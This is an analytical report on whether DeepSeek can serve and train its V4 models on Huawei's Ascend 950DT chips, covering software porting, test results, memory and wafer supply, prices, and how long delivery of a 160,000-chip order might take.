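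A real training run would probably use fewer chips. With 20,000, the same assumptions give 11 failures and just under two hours of lost time a day. After each failure, the run would also have to repeat any work it had done since it last saved a copy of the model.

Like a broken link, a slow chip can hold up thousands of others during training but only its own group during inference, when the operator can send new requests elsewhere.

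A wrong calculation during inference spoils an answer, but during training it can change the model's parameters and affect every later step. Training is hard to keep stable even when the hardware works. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 describes sudden jumps in the training error that came back after engineers restored an earlier copy of the model. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and found two remedies, but could not fully explain why they work. On unfamiliar chips, engineers would also have to rule out faults in the hardware and its software.

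### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) is Huawei's equivalent. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a framework that works with both. PyTorch relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Kernels written for CUDA do not run on Ascend chips.

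Huawei supplies kernels for common operations, but V4 has several unusual parts, such as sparse attention, which compares each new token with only the most relevant pieces of the earlier text. According to DeepSeek's report, V4 would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations, but DeepSeek replaced most of them with "fused" kernels. A fused kernel combines several operations, so the chip does not have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that most layers of that newer model need only 15 kernels in prefill and 11 in decode. A fast Ascend version needs similarly fused kernels.

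Ascend chips also divide the work differently from Nvidia's. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication between Ascend chips, describes the 910C as having 48 cores, each with one unit for multiplying matrices and two for other operations. Programmers must keep all three units busy and plan how data moves between the main memory and the small buffers beside the units. The 950 generation adds support for a programming style closer to CUDA's, in which the programmer writes instructions for one thread and the chip runs them in many threads at once.

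DeepSeek writes many of its kernels in TileLang, a language that spares programmers some of these details. A compiler then turns the code into instructions for the chip. TileLang has a version for Ascend chips (SemiAnalysis, 2026), so engineers should have less code to write twice, although they still need to tune it for each chip.

#### Number formats

The 910C cannot calculate in FP8 or FP4, the formats V4 uses, so engineers convert the model to INT8. This format stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, plus a scale that converts them back to approximately the original values. INT8 numbers are evenly spaced, while FP8 numbers are closer together near zero. A few extreme values can therefore make INT8 round all the others coarsely, so engineers have to check that the converted model still answers well. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, uses INT8 in its recommended setup for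 V4-Flash on 910C-generation machines.

The 950DT makes this conversion unnecessary. Huawei says the Atlas 950 SuperPoD supports FP8 and MXFP4, the 4-bit format of V4's experts.

Huawei has also proposed its own 4-bit format, HiF4, for pre-training. In HiF4, 64 numbers share a main scale, compared with 16 in Nvidia's NVFP4. The group of 64 matches the width of Ascend's arithmetic units, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), which cites an estimate that the design would use about 10% less power. The product page does not list HiF4, so DeepSeek may not be able to use it at full speed on the 950DT.

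#### Communication between chips

V4's experts are spread across many chips, and DeepSeek combined the communication between chips and the experts' calculations in a single kernel. The kernel splits the experts into small groups so that a chip can run the calculations for one group while data for the next is still arriving.

DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The method made inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the combined kernel, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered most. DeepSeek's publicly released kernel, MegaMoE, is for CUDA. Huawei has its own combined kernels for sending tokens to experts and collecting the results.

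The report also gives a formula for how fast the links need to be. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro performs 6*hd* operations and transfers 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the amount of numbers that represent a token and *d* is the width of the expert. The chip can hide the communication behind the arithmetic if

arithmetic speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte

At one petaflop, a 950DT would need a link speed of about 163 gigabytes per second. Its links are rated at about 1,000 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 840 in the systems on sale, which is at least five times what it needs. Link speed should therefore not prevent DeepSeek from serving V4-Pro efficiently within a SuperPoD, provided the software uses the links well.

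#### Debugging

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the difficulties. Yu ran V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips to grade other models' answers, and also ran a version that could process images. The work required 12 changes to the source code of the Ascend plug-in for vLLM, another popular program for serving models.

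In the image version, the software merged several data streams too early when the model was split into two stages, which corrupted the output without causing a crash. Other faults appeared only under sustained load, when kernels tried to read invalid memory addresses and the service stopped. Yu could not find the cause from the error messages, so Yu set up a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

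The text service worked best with about four requests at a time. With six, each request ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed and total output fell. This would be a serious problem for a service that depends on batches of hundreds of users, but the cause was probably software or settings. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, a software vendor's guide, reports a test of the same model on 16 Ascend 910B chips with 8, 16 and 32 simultaneous requests. All 480 requests at each level finished without errors. Alauda has a product to sell, and Yu tested a single machine with an early version of the plug-in, so neither result is strong evidence of how a large service run by DeepSeek's own engineers would perform.

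New models cause trouble on Nvidia chips too. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found that Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had the wrong size set for part of V4-Pro. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the program produced faulty output unless users changed a setting. But Nvidia users could switch to vLLM or SGLang, both of which worked on the day V4 came out.

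### From the failed training attempt to V4

DeepSeek reportedly tried to train R1's planned successor on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 but could not complete a successful run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that August that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips after the success of R1. It said DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and continued to work with Huawei on inference. Neither company published technical details, so it is unclear how much of the problem lay in the chips and how much in the software.

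Cooperation on inference went better. When R1 came out in January 2025, only Nvidia's software ran it well on the first day. For V4, Shan and colleagues found that both Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN worked on launch day, while AMD's chips produced only one or two tokens per second for each user. TrendForce reported that Huawei supported both V4 models on the 950 and two older generations. Huawei also supplied sample code for fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further training.

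DeepSeek's own service has also used Huawei chips since that day, according to Shan and colleagues, who do not give the type of chip or the share of traffic it handles. The chip was probably not the 950DT, which had not yet reached customers.

Ascend chips reportedly did some of V4's training, but Tech Buzz China points out that Huawei never specified the stage. The chips could have done fine-tuning or generated artificial training data, while Nvidia chips did all of the pre-training.

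#### The promised price cut

When DeepSeek released V4, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash. It had linked a price cut to Huawei's Ascend 950 systems and expected the cut in the second half of 2026, according to Republic World's *China's DeepSeek To Make Permanent 75% Price Cut on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model*. Chow and Chen refer specifically to SuperPoDs with the 950PR, so the notice is not clear evidence that DeepSeek planned early on to buy the 950DT.

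V4-Pro's price then fell earlier than expected and rose again.

| Date | V4-Pro output, yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|
| April 2026 (launch) | 24 |
| May 2026 | 6 |
| From 16 August 2026, off-peak | 13.5 |
| From 16 August 2026, peak hours | 27 |

The May price began as a temporary promotion that DeepSeek made permanent. Digital Pakistan, drawing on Reuters, reported that DeepSeek did not confirm whether a better supply of Huawei chips had allowed the price cut. The August figures come from CloudBase's *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment*. Fortune (2026) reported that V4-Flash's peak price rose more than fourfold on the same date, from $0.28 to $1.32 per million output tokens.

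The higher peak rate is consistent with a shortage of chips, but competition or a need for revenue could also have influenced it. The price rise came before Huawei expected to supply 950DT SuperPoDs in volume, so it does not contradict DeepSeek's forecast.

### Tests of inference on Ascend

The best-known test is in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes a system for running DeepSeek-R1 on the 910C. The system used separate groups of chips for prefill and decode, kept the cache in a shared pool of memory, and spread the experts over many chips.

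Each chip processed 6,688 tokens per second in prefill and produced 1,943 in decode, according to China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode*. Under a stricter limit on the delay between tokens, decode speed fell to 538 tokens per second because the system had to use smaller batches.

R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. If the 910C's INT8 speed is twice its 16-bit speed, these results mean that prefill used just under a third of the chip's rated arithmetic speed and decode used less than a tenth.

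China Research Collective writes that both results are well above those of Nvidia's H100 and H800. This conflicts with the Chinese reports mentioned earlier that a 910C delivers only about 60% of an H100's performance in inference. One likely reason is that specialists had tuned CloudMatrix for a single model, while the lower figure may reflect more ordinary software. *FlexNPU* (2026) ran the same model on all 384 chips of a CloudMatrix 384 to test another way of sharing them between prefill and decode. The test required the first token within a second and later ones at most 50 milliseconds apart, which is a reasonable standard for a chatbot.

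Less is known about the 950DT. Shan and colleagues examined a recording, made with Huawei's tools, of V4-Flash running on 16 of the chips. It shows different parts of the chip working at the same time. For example, the chip runs the expert that every token uses while it processes the selected experts, and a small processor on the chip plans the attention work in advance. Shan and colleagues concluded that Huawei had a working, optimised system on launch day, but left a comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 for a later article. SemiAnalysis's October benchmarks are for the 950PR, which has slower memory, so they are a poor guide to decode on the 950DT.

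Buyers cannot directly compare Huawei's published speeds for V4 with ordinary speeds in tokens per second, because Huawei reports the time for one decode step. V4 predicts tokens ahead, and the number it gets right depends on the text. Rather than assume an arbitrary number, Huawei leaves users to multiply the output by the number of tokens they typically get per step.

Software could change the results considerably before the Ulanqab site opens. Between V4's launch and early June, better software raised the output of Nvidia's B200 from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, at 50 tokens per second per user. AMD's chips improved more than a hundredfold in 26 days, though from a very poor start. Huawei's first V4 results therefore probably understate what the 950DT can do in late 2027.

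Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, including those in users' prompts, after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. At that rate, 160,000 chips would process 31 to 48 trillion, or 22–35% of the limit set by their arithmetic speed. Tech Buzz China puts demand for DeepSeek's API and enterprise products at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day in mid-2026. The planned cluster could therefore serve at least three times that demand, even if every customer used V4-Pro.

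Electricity use should not be a major disadvantage either. Tech Buzz China estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300 and a third as much as the 910C.

### Tests of training on Ascend

In July 2026, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published the most detailed account of training a DeepSeek model on Huawei hardware, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). The institute further trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of the finished V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips to improve it at operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. The model's average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

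With the publicly available setup, the model's useful calculations used only 11.7% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed. Engineers raised this to 34.2% by changing how they divided the model among the chips and rewriting kernels. Huawei has reported about 30% for a training run on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips.

In the institute's measurements of the original setup, communication took up 52% of the time. Traffic between experts was only a small part of this because the SuperPoD's links are fast. Combining partial results from chips that shared the same calculations took more than three times as long as that traffic, and passing data between successive stages of the model took two and a half times as long.

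The slowest kernel, which calculated how to adjust the sparse attention, took 17% of the computing time. The vector units that do its arithmetic were busy less than 10% of the time because the kernel mostly found and moved scattered data. Ordinary multiplication of large tables kept the matrix units busy 85–95% of the time. Inference does not adjust the model, so it does not need the slow kernel. A company can therefore have excellent inference software for a chip and still need to do a lot of work before it can train models on it.

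*SLAI T-Rex* shows that a model of V4-Pro's size can be trained on Ascend at a respectable speed. But the institute used a pool of about 100,000 documents for the first stage and 10,000 worked examples for the second, a tiny amount compared with the 33 trillion tokens of V4-Pro's pre-training. The training did not test whether a large cluster can keep working for weeks.

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is better evidence on that point. Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators to train the model on over 35 trillion tokens. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses an average of 48 billion per token, so its training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than V4-Pro's pre-training. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

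Meituan said the chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, so they were probably not 910Cs or 950s. On that basis, Tech Buzz China suggested they were Huawei's older 910B or a similar chip from another company. Tech Buzz China estimates that the run took about 33 days if the chips achieved 30% of their rated speed while working. Meituan has not published the actual duration, the failure rate or the time spent on recovery, so the cost of the run is unknown. Meituan designed LongCat around the chips' limits, for example by storing common patterns of tokens in a large table to reduce arithmetic.

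Liao's remarks about Huawei's largest clusters suggest that the company expects customers to train on the 950DT. Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) to pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. If training sped up in proportion to the number of chips, 160,000 950DTs would need about 15 days.

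DeepSeek's cluster would therefore have enough computing power to train a large model. But the final training run uses only perhaps a fifth or less of the total computing power needed to develop a model, because developers first test many smaller versions. A laboratory that already has Nvidia chips and working CUDA software would have to move all of these experiments to Huawei chips or risk discovering problems only in the final run. DeepSeek has more to gain by moving inference first and leaving its Nvidia chips free for training.

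The chips at Ulanqab could still help train new models. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and it takes most of the time. DeepSeek could produce them on its Huawei chips at night, when it has fewer users, and adjust the parameters on Nvidia chips elsewhere.

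Rounding is the main technical obstacle to splitting reinforcement learning between Nvidia and Ascend chips. Computers round after each addition, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. DeepSeek has designed its kernels so that training and inference match to the last bit, and it checks TileLang kernels against CUDA versions. It would have to achieve the same match on Ascend or find a way to tolerate small differences.

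## How fast Huawei can supply the chips

The supply of memory, more than of processors, will probably determine how quickly DeepSeek gets its chips. Estimates put Huawei's 2026 output at roughly 200,000 to 300,000 Ascend 950DTs. If production stayed at that level and DeepSeek received a quarter of it, delivering all 160,000 chips would take two to three years. If Chinese memory production grows in 2027 as analysts expect, the wait could fall to about a year.

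### Processor dies

SMIC makes the 950DT's processor dies with N+3, its best process in mass production. According to Epoch AI, each chip has two of these dies, of about 400 square millimetres each. The 910C also has two dies, of about 665 square millimetres each.

Smaller dies improve the yield, because one defect can ruin a die and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

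yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The formula then gives 18% for a 910C die and 35% for a 950DT die. The 70% is an assumption and not a figure from SMIC, and Huawei can sell some imperfect dies with the faulty cores switched off. But the calculation shows why Huawei probably chose smaller dies.

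DeepSeek's order would need only about 8,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries make dies, if 35% of the dies worked and a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of this size, so about 50 would work. Each chip uses two dies, so a wafer would supply enough for 25 chips, and about 20 would remain after packaging.

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. DeepSeek's order would use four days of the 2026 capacity. Only part of that capacity runs the N+3 process, and Huawei also needs dies for phones and other Ascend chips. Still, a tenth of SMIC's 2026 capacity could supply the order in about six weeks.

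Other reports describe SMIC as a more serious obstacle. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the foundry's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. That figure covers the whole company, including older processes, so it does not show that the advanced lines were full.

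SMIC's revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, as AI-related demand exceeded its forecast. But the products listed in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) are power chips, specialty memory and controllers, which go into AI systems alongside the accelerators. Competition for advanced dies is probably growing, but there is little evidence that it limited 950DT production in 2026.

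Huawei is also building its own chip factories. Once they are fully running, they could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three months for similar processes. At that pace, if SMIC gave Huawei more capacity, the first extra chips would be ready about eight months later.

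### Why memory is the tightest step

Each 950DT needs four stacks of HBM, so DeepSeek's order would need 640,000 stacks, or 800,000 if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. Epoch AI infers that each stack has eight memory dies in the 96-gigabyte version and twelve in the 144-gigabyte version. Each chip therefore contains 32 or 48 working memory dies but only two large processor dies.

SemiAnalysis identified memory as the main limit on Huawei's chip supply a year before DeepSeek's plan became public. It estimated that SMIC could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascend chips because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It also noted that Chinese negotiators had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not for access to TSMC or better chipmaking machines. In September 2026, one of Bloomberg's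 sources also named memory as a limit on the supply of 950DTs.

The shortage stems largely from a US rule announced on 2 December 2024, which restricts sales of advanced HBM to China, including by South Korean companies. According to SemiAnalysis, the rule covers anything more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation, and companies had until 31 December to comply fully. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the month before the deadline. Chinese buyers ended up with 13 million stockpiled stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

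This stockpile is of little use for the 950DT. Epoch AI reports that it consists largely of 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks, while even the smaller version of the 950DT needs faster stacks that hold 24 gigabytes. Huawei can use the old memory to make more 910Cs, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei partly avoided the HBM shortage by using a different type of memory in the 950PR. SemiAnalysis had forecast that Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and considered slower types of memory unsuitable for large-scale inference. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million is higher mainly because half of the chips are 950PRs. The 950DT cannot use the 950PR's memory without losing the memory speed that makes it useful for decode.

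### Who makes Huawei's memory

Huawei presents HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, the memory in the 950PR and 950DT, as its own HBM technologies. It has not said where or how they are made, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei developed both with CXMT, China's largest memory maker.

Epoch AI suspects that HiBL is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory common in phones and laptops, than to standard HBM. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the processor dies for standard HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large volumes. HiZQ is much faster than HiBL and is probably true HBM.

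Huawei is at least doing some of the design work for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An early programme for ISSCC, a chip conference in February 2027, lists a Huawei paper on an HBM design, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). But Huawei still needs a company to make the memory dies and stack them.

CXMT is the obvious candidate, but it has only recently begun making advanced HBM. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In late October, two people told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, says CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to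 begin limited production within two months.

At a yield of 25%, CXMT would need to start about 3.2 million stacks to get the 800,000 working ones that DeepSeek's order may need, while SK Hynix would need to start about 1.1 million. One of CXMT's two sample versions is an update meant to improve the yield, so the gap may narrow.

Memory speed could be another problem. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. The 950DT needs 1 terabyte per second from each of its four memory stacks to reach its rated 4 terabytes per second. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.82 per stack, which would give the chip about 3.3 in total. This is only a rough check, because Huawei's own design may differ from the samples.

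CXMT has plenty of ordinary memory capacity. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that it devotes only 8.6% of its memory wafers to HBM in 2026. To convert more lines to HBM, CXMT needs equipment that makes vertical connections through each die and experience in stacking dies without damaging them. SemiAnalysis reports that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected new US restrictions, and that Chinese packaging companies are adding stacking capacity.

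It is unclear how CXMT could have supplied much memory for the 950DT in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, would provide nearly a million stacks of HBM that year, enough for 240,000 of the chips. But *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. CXMT may be supplying Huawei with an older type of HBM, Huawei may be using more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumes, or the estimate may be too high.

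A November report by The Information supports the second explanation, at least for Huawei's next chip, the 960DT. According to the summary in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei told some customers that the chip would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some to obtain the memory themselves. The report also describes smugglers bringing restricted memory into China through intermediaries.

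The amount is unknown. The Information acknowledged it could not establish the full extent, and the technology site TechRadar noted that the report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and cited no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with the rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

Epoch AI had already assumed that smuggled memory would go into 80,000 Ascend 950DT chips in 2026. It based this number on unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

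### Packaging and assembly

In packaging, a company mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very fine wiring that connects them. A failure at this step can ruin working parts. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of earlier Ascend chips survived packaging. At that rate, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would require parts for 200,000, and the 40,000 failures could waste up to 160,000 memory stacks.

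China is stronger in packaging than in chipmaking. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI expects memory to limit output more than packaging does until 2028. It says its output estimates would be upper limits if packaging or processor dies ran short first. Neither Huawei nor these companies have published how much packaging capacity is available for the 950DT, so packaging is the least certain step.

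Finished chips then go onto cards and into servers and SuperPoDs, which shortages can also delay. In September, Huawei's Eric Xu told journalists that optical modules were in short supply worldwide and that their makers were charging very high premiums, according to 芯智讯. A SuperPoD needs many optical modules, so DeepSeek might have to wait for complete machines even after Huawei has made the chips.

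### Estimates of output

Estimates of Huawei's production may count dies, chips or cards. The 950DT and the 910C each contain two main processor dies, so the number of dies is at least twice the number of chips. Each card holds one chip, so 160,000 cards contain 160,000 chips.

In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the Ascend line. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* adds that these projections included dies already in stock and allowed for production losses. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, leaving 400,000 for other products. SemiWiki reported a production goal of only about 100,000 units for the chip that became the 950DT.

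| Source | Date of estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | All Ascend chips, 2025 | 805,000 |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | 910C chips planned for 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | Dies for all Ascend products, 2026 | Up to 1.6 million |
| SemiWiki | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Production goal for the 950DT | About 100,000 |
| Bloomberg | September 2026 | 950DT chips, 2026 | Low hundreds of thousands |
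| Epoch AI | 2026 | All Ascend chips, 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 950DT chips, 2026 | 320,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips would require about 3 million dies, nearly twice the 1.6 million that Huawei had planned a year earlier, according to Bloomberg. Epoch AI says the Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

The total consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Without the 80,000 chips that depend on smuggled memory, the 950DT estimate would be 240,000. Both figures fit Bloomberg's "low hundreds of thousands", but the estimates are not fully independent, because they all rest on uncertain information about the same memory supply.

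Many of the 950DTs made in 2026 will not reach customers until 2027, because Huawei expected large-scale supply to begin only around the turn of the year.

### Prices and the cost of the order

Huawei's prices also point to a shortage. On 10 September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Bloomberg reported an increase of about 60% in three months. Both reports can be correct because they cover different periods and the price depends on the contract.

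| Chip | Start of 2026, yuan | July 2026, yuan | September 2026, yuan | September price per TB/s of memory speed, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Not on sale | About 170,000–210,000 | Above 250,000 | Above 62,000 |
| 950PR | About 60,000 | Not reported | Above 80,000 | Above 50,000 |
| 910C | About 90,000 | Not reported | Above 110,000 | Above 34,000 |

The July prices for the 950DT follow from the increases that Reuters reported. The last column divides each September price by the chip's memory speed, using 3.2 terabytes per second for the 910C. Per unit of memory speed, the 950DT costs almost twice as much as the 910C. DeepSeek could not buy 910Cs instead because they had sold out by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026).

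Reuters' sources attributed the increases to the cost of HBM, for which Chinese buyers often pay several times the price abroad. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that an HBM3E unit cost about $4,000 in November, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four in a 950DT would cost about $16,000 (107,000 yuan), more than 40% of the card's September price. Huawei may pay much less for Chinese memory or for stacks it bought earlier.

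HBM is unlikely to be the only cause. The 950PR's price rose by about a third during 2026, even though the chip probably contains no HBM. Other memory has also become more expensive, SMIC has raised its prices, and Huawei can charge more when customers have few alternatives.

At 250,000 yuan per card, 160,000 cards would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion. That is most of the $7 billion DeepSeek raised in June, and it excludes the building, networks and other equipment. A large customer may negotiate a discount, but "above 250,000" means some buyers were paying more.

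AsiaAI.FYI's estimate of $2.56 billion is much lower because it assumes $16,000 per chip. The price increase over the summer explains only part of the difference, since Huawei was already quoting the equivalent of about $25,000 to $31,000 in July. AsiaAI.FYI does not explain where its assumed price came from, but it is very close to the price of a 910C in September. Epoch AI noted that there was no authoritative price and assumed about $20,000, which would put the order at $3.2 billion.

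### Other buyers

Huawei's Xu told journalists that the company lacked the capacity to supply even the Chinese market and therefore had no plans for a broad expansion abroad. Xu expects global supply and demand for AI hardware to balance around 2029, and perhaps later in mainland China.

DeepSeek will have to compete with much larger companies for Huawei's chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buys more chips from Huawei than from any other Chinese supplier, according to Reuters. It also buys from Huawei's smaller rivals. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and gave ByteDance some chips that Iluvatar had intended to use itself. Huawei probably cannot supply all the chips ByteDance wants, since ByteDance would otherwise have little reason to take so many from a smaller supplier.

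Huawei's own projects also need the chip. Together, its 256,000-card cluster, the new building at Horinger and DeepSeek's site would need 492,000 950DTs, about a year and a half of production at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026. The total would be lower if the large cluster uses other chips or is partly meant for DeepSeek.

Exports should have less effect. Xu said that Huawei was supplying only very limited quantities to a few foreign customers and prioritizing Chinese customers with urgent needs. DeepSeek seems to qualify, as do ByteDance and every other Chinese developer short of computing power.

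Rival chip designers will also compete for the memory. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) reports that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028.

### How long delivery would take

The delivery time depends on Huawei's annual output and on DeepSeek's share of it:

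delivery time in years = 160,000 ÷ (annual output × DeepSeek's share)

The table is based on the assumption that deliveries begin in January 2027, when Huawei expects to be supplying the chip in volume, and continue at a steady rate.

| 950DT output per year | DeepSeek receives a quarter | DeepSeek receives half |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.2 years (March 2030) | 1.6 years (August 2028) |
| 300,000 | 2.1 years (February 2029) | 1.1 years (January 2028) |
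| 500,000 | 1.3 years (April 2028) | 0.6 years (August 2027) |
| 800,000 | 0.8 years (October 2027) | 0.4 years (May 2027) |

DeepSeek is more likely to get a quarter of Huawei's output than half. If Huawei divided its output among the three large projects in proportion to their size, DeepSeek would get about a third, and orders from ByteDance and smaller customers would reduce that further. Strong government support could raise DeepSeek's share, but other buyers would then have to wait longer.

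The first two rows of the table assume no growth, which is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI expected mass production of the 950DT to start only in the second half of 2026. If Huawei made 200,000 to 300,000 chips in six months, it would already be producing at a rate of 400,000 to 600,000 a year.

The expected growth in Chinese memory production supports the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip, so chips finished in 2027 would contain memory started between August 2026 and July 2027.

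If CXMT expanded steadily from almost nothing at the beginning of 2025, it would start about 385,000 HBM wafers in that period, compared with about 105,000 for chips finished in 2026. Allowing for the fall in its share, Huawei would have about 3.4 times as much Chinese HBM in 2027 as in 2026. If Epoch AI is right that the 2026 supply was enough for 240,000 chips, the 2027 supply would be enough for roughly 800,000, even without better yields.

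Huawei is unlikely to make that many. The calculation assumes that every chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, and the same supply would be enough for only about 540,000 chips with 144 gigabytes each. Huawei also plans to launch the 960DT in early 2027, and each of those chips needs as much memory as three 96-gigabyte 950DTs. If half of the memory went to the 960DT, the other half would be enough for about 400,000 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs.

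Huawei's plans for its next machine also suggest that it expects memory to remain scarce. *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, cites experts who attribute the reduced size of the planned 960 SuperPoD to limits on production capacity and HBM. CXMT's poor yields in October are another reason for caution, although raising them from 25% to 50% would double the usable stacks from the same wafers.

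Huawei could therefore plausibly make 400,000 to 500,000 950DTs in 2027. At that rate, if a quarter of the chips went to DeepSeek, its order would take 1.3 to 1.6 years to fill. This agrees with Bloomberg's report that delivery could take more than a year. To fill the order within a year using a quarter of its output, Huawei would have to make at least 640,000 chips.

At that plausible rate, DeepSeek would have 100,000 to 125,000 chips by the end of 2027 and the rest by spring or summer 2028. The site could still open on time, because only part of it is due to start running in late 2027 or early 2028. If output stayed at 200,000 to 300,000 a year, a quarter of it would give DeepSeek only 50,000 to 75,000 chips by the end of 2027. If production takes eight months, SMIC would have to start the processor dies for those chips by about April 2027.

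## How Chinese AI companies obtain Nvidia computing power

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for any large rental of this kind. Chinese companies may also buy an older Nvidia chip, the H200, if the US and Chinese governments approve, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it to China. No public record shows DeepSeek renting chips abroad, though anonymous sources allege that it has used smuggled ones.

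### How renting abroad works

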